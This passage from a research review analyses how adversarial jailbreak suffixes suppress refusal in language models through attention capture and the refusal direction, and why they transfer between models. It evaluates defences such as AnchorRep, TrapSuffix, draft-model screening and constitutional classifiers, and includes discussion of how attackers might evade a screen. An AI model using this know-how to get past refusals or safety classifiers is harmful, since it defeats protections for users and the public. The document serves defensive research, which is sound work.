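Another account of how suffixes work starts at an earlier point in the computation, with the attention heads. Each head mixes what earlier tokens hold, using weights that come from a score for each token and add up to 1:

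weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

Because the weights have a fixed total, a token can lose influence without changing at all.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, one from a harmful request with a score of 1 and one from some added text with a score of 0. The request gets a weight of 0.73 and the added text 0.27. If a suffix raises the second score to 3, the request's weight falls to 0.12. If the request's token holds 10 units of refusal and the added text holds none, the head's contribution to refusal drops from 7.3 to 1.2. If the suffix's token instead holds −1 units, which count against refusal, the contribution falls further, to about 0.3.

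The suffix can therefore draw the head's attention away from the request, subtract from refusal, or do both. Drawing attention away can reduce the head's contribution to refusal only as far as zero, while subtraction can make it negative. Drawing attention away only requires the target model's heads to attend strongly to the suffix. Subtraction also requires the target to represent the suffix as opposed to refusal.

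The evidence for crowding out comes mainly from Ben-Tov and colleagues, who found that suffixes with a larger share of the attention output work on more requests. When they searched for suffixes with a larger share, the suffixes they found worked on up to five times as many requests in some cases. Suppressing the share at least halved the success rate and barely affected ordinary use. A larger share therefore probably helps to cause success.

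Subtraction has some support too. Language models are known to have attention sinks, which are tokens, such as punctuation and the start-of-text marker, that attract far more attention than their content seems to warrant. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix tokens tend to become sinks. Strengthening their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% rise could be from 10% to about 38%. The sinks also changed activations along the refusal direction, and these changes added up across layers until little of the refusal signal was left.

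The attention account describes an earlier step than the refusal-direction account, so the two are compatible. The suffix captures attention, which reduces the model's activation along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had seen both steps with a single suffix on one small model.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal direction back to the heads that feed it in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, using successful jailbreaks of several types, including suffixes. Some heads in the early layers responded to plain harmful requests but were suppressed under attack, and the added text actively pushed their output down, as subtraction would. But other heads, in the middle layers, responded to the attacks at least as strongly as to the plain requests.

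The middle layers therefore still carried a substantial refusal signal while the model complied. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable early heads, without any attack, raised compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing these heads is thus enough to prevent refusal, though Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways. The sample was small and unusual because, of about 10,000 attempted attacks, only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 succeeded on a request that the model otherwise refused.

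A suffix can apparently jailbreak a model without erasing the refusal signal everywhere, so how much it weakens that signal may depend a good deal on the layer where we measure it.

None of this explains transfer between models. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested each suffix only on its source model, and finding attention sinks in several models doesn't show that the same suffix creates them in more than one. A suffix that captures attention might transfer more easily than one that pushes activations in a particular direction, because most language models probably have tokens that attract attention for no obvious reason. But a token's attention score depends on weights that each model learned separately.

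The one comparison between a source and a target model suggests that a suffix loses much of its effect on the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* estimated how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's reading of the user's intent by deleting that part and measuring how the model's predictions changed. In a worked example, a suffix fitted to Llama 2 7B Chat accounted for 63% of the influence on that model but only 35% on the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, where the words of the harmful request had more influence.

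Swapping the two halves of the suffix also cut its share on the source model, from 63% to 40%. Its effect evidently depended on the exact order of its tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that machine-made prompts transfer best when they depend less on word order. One example can't show how common this is, and influence on predictions is not quite the same as attention.

### Comparing suffixes that are equally strong on the source

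We still need to measure whether the shift a suffix causes along the source model's refusal direction predicts the shift it causes along the target model's. The comparison needs a common scale because the two models' activations may differ in size.

Dividing the suffix push by the squared length of the model's refusal direction r provides one:

scaled push = suffix push / (r · r).

A value of 1 means the suffix moved the prompt along r by the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts. In the two-number example, the push is 24 and r · r is 25, so the scaled push is 0.96.

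The test would start with suffixes that jailbreak the source model about equally often, say on 55% to 65% of a fixed set of prompts. Some will transfer to the target model and others will not. Because the suffixes are about equally strong on the source, a difference between the two groups can't come from some being better attacks. Researchers would then measure each suffix's scaled push in both models on the same prompts and compute the correlation.

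The table shows two imaginary outcomes for four such suffixes. An asterisk marks a suffix that transfers.

| Suffix | Push in source | Push in target, outcome 1 | Push in target, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6* | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5* | 0.6* |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5* |

In both outcomes, the suffixes that transfer push the target hardest, so a regression on the target alone would look the same. But the correlation between the two columns of pushes is 0.98 in outcome 1 and −0.22 in outcome 2. Only outcome 1 would support the refusal-direction view as an account of transfer. If the suffixes that transfer didn't push the target any harder than the rest, the view would be wrong about the target as well.

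The correlation should include every suffix in the matched set, because keeping only the clearest successes and failures would exaggerate it. It should also use prompts that were not used to search for any of the suffixes, and layers chosen in advance on other data. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 85 independent suffixes give an 80% chance of detecting it. Ball and colleagues' suffixes should supply plenty of candidates, at least for models that are not too hard to break.

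A low correlation might also reflect noisy measurements. Suppose that pushes measured again with new prompts correlated with the original ones at 0.8 in the source model and 0.5 in the target. Even a perfect correlation between the models would then be measured as only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63.

Interpreting a high correlation would require two further comparisons. The first, with random strings of the same length, would show whether the models respond alike to any odd text or only to fitted suffixes. The second, with movement along unrelated directions, such as the happiness direction that Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used, would show whether the agreement is specific to refusal. If a suffix moves both models in similar ways along every direction, the similar-representations view explains the result better, and refusal is one of many things the models represent alike. Given the evidence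 for several refusal directions, it would also make sense to repeat the test for the part that different kinds of refusal share.

Researchers can measure a suffix's push even when the suffix fails on the target. They could therefore compare pushes on a model like Llama 3 8B, where almost every suffix fails, to find out whether the suffixes don't move its activations along the refusal direction or move them the right way but not far enough, which success rates alone can't show.

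Correlated pushes could still be a by-product of whatever causes compliance. To check, one could restore the target model's activation along its refusal direction to its level without the suffix and see whether the model refuses again. Making an equal change along a random direction would be the control. Measuring how much of the attention output comes from the suffix in each model would then help show where a transfer fails. The suffix may not capture the target's attention, or it may do so without suppressing the refusal signal.

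## What the accounts predict for safeguards

Each account of transfer predicts that some safeguards will work and others will not, so testing a safeguard can also test the accounts. The table lists the predictions for a developer whose model is attacked with suffixes fitted to other models.

| View | What should reduce transfer | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | Flattening the model's loss, or turning its slopes away from those of public models | Keeping the model's gradients secret |
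| Refusal direction | Giving the model several ways to refuse, or training it to refuse without the usual direction | Tailoring the defence to one source model |
| Similar representations | Moving the model's representations away from those of public models | Rotating the model's internal axes |
| Shared behaviour | Changing how the model answers harmful requests that come with odd text | Internal changes that leave its answers the same |
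| Weak targets | Ordinary safety training | Distance from public models |

All the accounts predict that keeping a model's weights secret won't stop suffixes from transferring to it. On the aligned-gradients view, this is because an attacker can use the gradient from a public model instead. If the refusal-direction view is right, the weakness is in the target model, so a model that can refuse in more than one way should resist suffixes from any source.

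Only the similar-representations view implies that a model is safer simply because its representations differ from those of other models. Like the shared-behaviour view, it also implies that a company's risk rises when someone trains a public model on its model's answers, since Angell and colleagues found that suffixes from distilled models transferred better. The two views differ only over a defence that rearranges a model's representations without changing its answers, and nobody seems to have built one.

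### Moving a model away from its neighbours

Wertheizer and colleagues' defence, AnchorRep, is the most direct test of the similar-representations prediction. It retrains a model so that its representations of harmful prompts differ from those of a second model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. The training adjusts a small set of added weights and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The training data consist of 30 harmful prompts, 500 pieces of ordinary text and 200 harmless prompts that sound risky, and include no jailbreak suffixes.

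The training minimises a sum of five terms:

loss = γ × similarity − α × alignment + β × drift + ε × output change + δ × refusal loss.

- Similarity is the centered kernel alignment between the model and the anchor at a middle layer.
- Alignment is the cosine between the activations for harmful prompts and the model's own refusal direction.
- Drift is the distance that activations move from their original values, with harmless prompts counting five times as much as harmful ones.
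- Output change is the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to harmless prompts.
- Refusal loss is low when the model gives a standard refusal to a harmful prompt.

The first term pushes the model away from the anchor. The second and fifth make it refuse, and the third and fourth protect its ordinary abilities.

Wertheizer and colleagues applied this to five models and attacked each with about 2,000 suffixes from 20 source models. On Mistral-7B, with Qwen-1.5-7B as the anchor, the attacks' success rate fell from 36.0% to 1.1%. The defended Mistral gave no garbled answers to harmless prompts, and its scores on general tests barely changed. It refused 26.2% of the 1,320 harmless but risky-sounding prompts in an over-refusal test, up from 22.1%.

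Nearly all the evidence comes from Mistral. The other four models (Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium) had success rates between 1.1% and 2.9% before the defence, so there was almost no transfer to remove. On Llama-3, even the direction of the change depends on the judge. The automated pipeline put the success rate at 2.5% before the defence and 2.9% after it, while manual checking gave 1.5% and 0.4%. The judges disagree partly because defended models often seem to comply without giving any usable content. For example, the defended Llama-3 described an imaginary "Cerebro-Reader 3000" when asked to design a machine for hacking into people's minds.

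### Did the distance do the work?

To find out what the repulsion term contributes, Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Mistral with different values of the term's weight, γ, and kept the weights of the other terms fixed. The last two columns give the similarity between the retrained Mistral and its anchor.

| γ | Transferred suffixes that worked (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) | Similarity on harmful prompts | Similarity on harmful prompts with suffixes |
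|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | +32.4 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.0 | +76.4 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.35 | 0.0 | +50.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1 | +4.1 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | +49.0 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Transfer was zero without repulsion, so the other terms were enough to stop the suffixes, even though Mistral stayed twice as similar to its anchor on harmful prompts as it did at the chosen setting. Wertheizer and colleagues accept this and argue that repulsion instead limits the effect of the other terms, which would otherwise make the model refuse far too much.

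The chosen setting is the only one in the table that combines low transfer with little extra over-refusal, which supports their argument. But containment should presumably get stronger as γ rises, while the over-refusal figures show no steady trend. Each row also comes from a single training run. Two runs of the Llama-3 defence with the same settings lowered over-refusal by 7.7 and 27.5 points, so a gap of about 30 points between single runs could be largely due to chance. The final design emerged from roughly 300 training runs, enough that a few are likely to give good results by chance.

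The last column is the hardest to reconcile with the similar-representations view. When harmful prompts carry a suffix, as they do in an attack, Mistral's similarity to the anchor is 0.35 with the chosen amount of repulsion and 0.36 with none. The repulsion term reduced similarity on plain prompts but had almost no effect on prompts with suffixes, which are the inputs that matter for transfer.

Removing the alignment term instead also gave zero transfer, but raised over-refusal by 30 points. Removing the refusal loss, which teaches standard refusals, let 6% of suffixes through and garbled 18% of the answers to harmless prompts. So no single term is essential, though the refusal loss comes closest. A run with only the refusal loss and the two protective terms would amount to ordinary safety training on 30 prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues don't report such a run, but if it did as well as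 AnchorRep at the same level of over-refusal, the weak-targets view would explain the result.

The choice of anchor, the model that Mistral is trained to move away from, raises a similar doubt. If suffixes transfer because models share geometry, the anchor should have geometry similar to Mistral's. But the anchor, Qwen-1.5-7B, was dissimilar to Mistral before training, and its suffixes still worked on the undefended Mistral 47% of the time, more often than those of any other model except Mistral itself. After training, no model's suffixes worked on Mistral more than 3% of the time.

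In early runs, Vicuna resisted other models' suffixes best when its anchor was an undefended copy of itself. The similar-representations view could explain this if the undefended Vicuna shares geometry with all the source models, because moving away from it would then mean moving away from them too. One test is whether the suffixes that lost the most power came from the sources whose similarity to the target fell the most. This test wouldn't work on Mistral, because almost every suffix fails on it after training.

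The defence also works where nothing transfers between models. Suffixes moved from one request to another had worked on Mistral about half the time, and training cut this to 1.8%. Mistral also became safer with no suffix at all. Of 100 plain harmful requests, the original complied with 5 in English, 12 in Spanish and 5 in Chinese, and the defended version with 0, 2 and 2. All of this looks like a general gain in safety. (The low figures for the original also suggest that suffixes added something real on Mistral, although the requests were different ones.)

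A defence evidently doesn't have to target the similarity between models to stop suffixes from transferring. Four earlier defences alter how a model represents harmful text without referring to any other model, and three of them cut transfer to Mistral to between 1% and 2%. The fourth, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, left it at 34%. The three successful defences also garbled between 10% and 34% of the answers to harmless prompts. Because the judge counts a garbled answer as a failed attack, this damage may account for part of their success. AnchorRep did much less harm to ordinary use.

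### Near-copies that resist the old suffixes

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (February 2026) report a case in which no suffix transferred between a model and a lightly retrained copy of it, although such transfer should be easy, judging by Starling and OpenChat. They retrained Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B with small adapters so that certain rare tokens look promising to a suffix search, but the model gives harmless answers when they appear. A search on the defended model should then either stall or produce a suffix that contains some of these tokens, which makes the suffix traceable.

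Du and colleagues also fitted suffixes to the original models, using a search designed to improve transfer. The suffixes worked on 38% to 89% of requests to the model they were fitted to, but none worked on the retrained copy of that model.

The traps mislead searches run on the defended copy, but these searches ran on the original, so the traps can't be the reason. A more likely reason is the rest of the training, which uses harmful requests followed by random tokens with trap tokens mixed in. Part of the loss rewards a harmless answer over the harmful one, so the copy learns to respond differently to the kind of input that a suffix attack uses. Training and testing also appear to use the same 100 requests, so the copy may have learned to resist those in particular.

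Du and colleagues didn't measure representational similarity, but the adapter adds only about 16 megabytes, so it probably leaves the representations of ordinary text almost unchanged. If so, two models can have very similar representations of ordinary text and still share none of these weaknesses, contrary to the pattern among the pairs that Angell and colleagues studied. This is consistent with the shared-behaviour view, since the two models no longer behave alike on harmful requests with odd text attached. It is also consistent with the weak-targets view, since the copy is a better-defended target.

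AnchorRep produced the same effect. Suffixes fitted to the original Mistral worked on it 77% of the time and on the defended version 3% of the time. Starling and OpenChat may differ only in ways that have little to do with refusal, which would explain why suffixes transfer between them so easily. Whether suffixes transfer to a near-copy may therefore depend on what the retraining changed rather than how much. A simple control would be to retrain a model just as lightly on harmless text only. If the old suffixes still worked on that copy, small changes in general would not be enough to stop them.

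Attacks on models with the trap defence succeeded about 8% of the time, not the 1% that Du and colleagues report in their results. They leave out successful jailbreaks whose suffix contains a trap token, on the grounds that the defender can trace them. Across three models, five types of attack and 100 requests each, 124 attacks succeeded, and they excluded 109 of these. (The abstract gives 0.01%, apparently by reading the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) The exclusion hardly affects the result for suffixes from the original models, because those suffixes generally lack a trap token.

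Suffixes fitted to the retrained models also still worked on other models, so retraining may protect a model without doing much to protect others. Suffixes fitted to the retrained Qwen worked on four other open models 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the original Qwen. For Llama-3, the average fell from about 21% to 8% after retraining.

### Using transfer to catch a jailbreak

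Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes trying each prompt on a very small model before it reaches the large one. The small model generates 20 draft answers, and a safety classifier checks each draft together with the prompt. If the classifier marks more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because nobody sees them.

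The proposal relies on attacks transferring from large models to small ones, but this transfer is uneven. Cai and colleagues fitted jailbreaks to Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Suffixes transferred at rates of up to 0.88 to the weakest small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, but at far lower rates to the newer SmolLM2 models.

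Partial transfer is enough for detection. Suppose a system generates 20 drafts and refuses if at least 4 are unsafe. If a suffix gives each draft an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, the system refuses 89% of the time. At 10% per draft, it refuses only 13% of the time. A harmless prompt with a 1% chance per draft is refused less than once in 10,000 times. Real drafts of the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so detection would separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in practice.

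With OPT-125M writing the drafts, the system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for suffixes but under 8% for a method that produces readable prompts. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the classifier alone. However, those prompts were ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, and harmless prompts that sound risky would be a harder test.

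The screen may not need the suffix to transfer. OPT-125M has no safety training, so it has no refusals for a suffix to overcome and might produce unsafe drafts for the plain request too. Cai and colleagues don't test this, because they compare jailbreak prompts with harmless ones rather than with the same harmful requests without the suffix. If the plain requests led to as many unsafe drafts, the screen would work because the small model is weak, as the weak-targets view suggests. That would help the defender, because the screen wouldn't depend on any similarity between the two models.

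An attacker who knows about the screen would want a suffix that works on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues think that differences in tokenizers and vocabulary make such a suffix hard to find, but they did not test this. Many suffixes work on their source model and few others, which suggests that finding one may not be so hard, at least if the small model refuses plain requests.

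### Classifiers that do a different job

If a chat model is paired with a separate safety classifier, a suffix that makes the model comply must also get past the classifier. The classifier was trained for a different task, judging whether text is harmful, and the suffix was not optimized against it.

A suffix's effect on a classifier also depends on what the classifier reads. An input classifier reads the request and the suffix, so the suffix could in principle mislead it. An output classifier reads only the answer, so the suffix can affect it only by changing what the chat model writes, and the answer must stay harmful to be useful to the attacker.

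On the refusal-direction view, a suffix that hides the harmfulness of a request from the model might also defeat a classifier that represents requests in a similar way. If the suffix suppresses only the model's step from recognising harm to refusing, the classifier should be unaffected. The second case is plausible because there is evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, but nobody has shown which case is more common for suffixes.

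Du and colleagues tested several open classifiers as comparisons for their own defence. Averaged over three models and five types of attack, the success rate was 53% with no defence, 26% when one classifier, Llama Guard, screened the prompts, and less than 1% when another, WildGuard, did. A separate task is evidently not enough by itself, and the quality of the classifier matters a great deal. The attacks were aimed only at the chat model, so the results measure how often they carried over to the classifiers and not how well the classifiers would resist direct attacks. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless prompts each classifier blocked.

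Commercial developers now build several such layers into one system. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* describes a first version with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Its successor, described in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer in the context of the request. The paper explains the change with an example in which "food flavorings" is a code word for chemical reagents. An answer about flavourings looks innocent unless it is read with the request that set up the code. The drawback, at least in principle, is that the exchange classifier also reads any suffix attached to the request.

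*Constitutional Classifiers++* (ICLR 2026) describes the full system. Classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system can also use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the chat model's own activations, much like measuring how far an activation lies along a direction. Anthropic's researchers tested combinations of these on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each combination to refuse only 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. The errors of a probe and an external classifier were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, and combining the two kinds improved robustness while reducing compute.

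The independence of errors matters for the same reason that transfer does. If two detectors each miss a share p of attacks, and their errors have a correlation of r, then both miss

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Attacks that fool both detectors are a form of transfer, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* in effect measures how much transfer remains between layers. However, people wrote its test attacks, and optimised suffixes might produce a different pattern of shared errors.

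### What a failed transfer test leaves open

If suffixes from many public models fail on a new model, an attacker who can only reuse such suffixes will probably fail too. But when none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 attempts. At that rate, an attacker with a thousand suffixes would expect about 30 successes.

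A failed transfer test is much weaker evidence about suffixes fitted to the tested model itself than about transferred ones. Wertheizer and colleagues tested both kinds of suffix before and after applying AnchorRep. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Transferred, before | Transferred, after | Direct, before | Direct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.0 | 1.1 | 76 | 40 |
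| Vicuna | 2.9 | 0.0 | 86 | 54 |
| Phi-3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 54 | 42 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 42 | 10 |
| Llama-3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

Before the defence was applied, Vicuna and Llama-3 looked almost equally safe against transferred suffixes, but direct attacks succeeded on 86% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of requests to Llama-3. After the defence, no transferred suffix worked on Vicuna, but direct attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The defence made direct attacks less successful on four of the five models, but by much less than one would expect from the transfer test alone.

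The defence weakened other kinds of attack less. Attacks that change a model's internal vectors directly still worked 40% to 88% of the time on the defended models. Some methods that rephrase the request in ordinary language also kept most or all of their success rate. One of them worked on 58% of requests to Mistral both before and after the defence.

Which test matters more depends on how attackers can access the model. Anyone can search directly for suffixes that work on a model with public weights, so the failure of suffixes from other models is weak evidence that it is safe. Attackers can't get the gradient of a model behind a commercial service, but they may still send many queries and revise a prompt based on the replies. Resisting such an attack, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, is better evidence of robustness than resisting transferred suffixes alone.

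Old suffixes are an even poorer guide to a model's safety after retraining. If last year's suffixes no longer work on an updated model, the update may have made the model safer, or it may only have moved the weaknesses to strings that nobody has searched for yet. The developer has to run a new search on the updated model to find out which.
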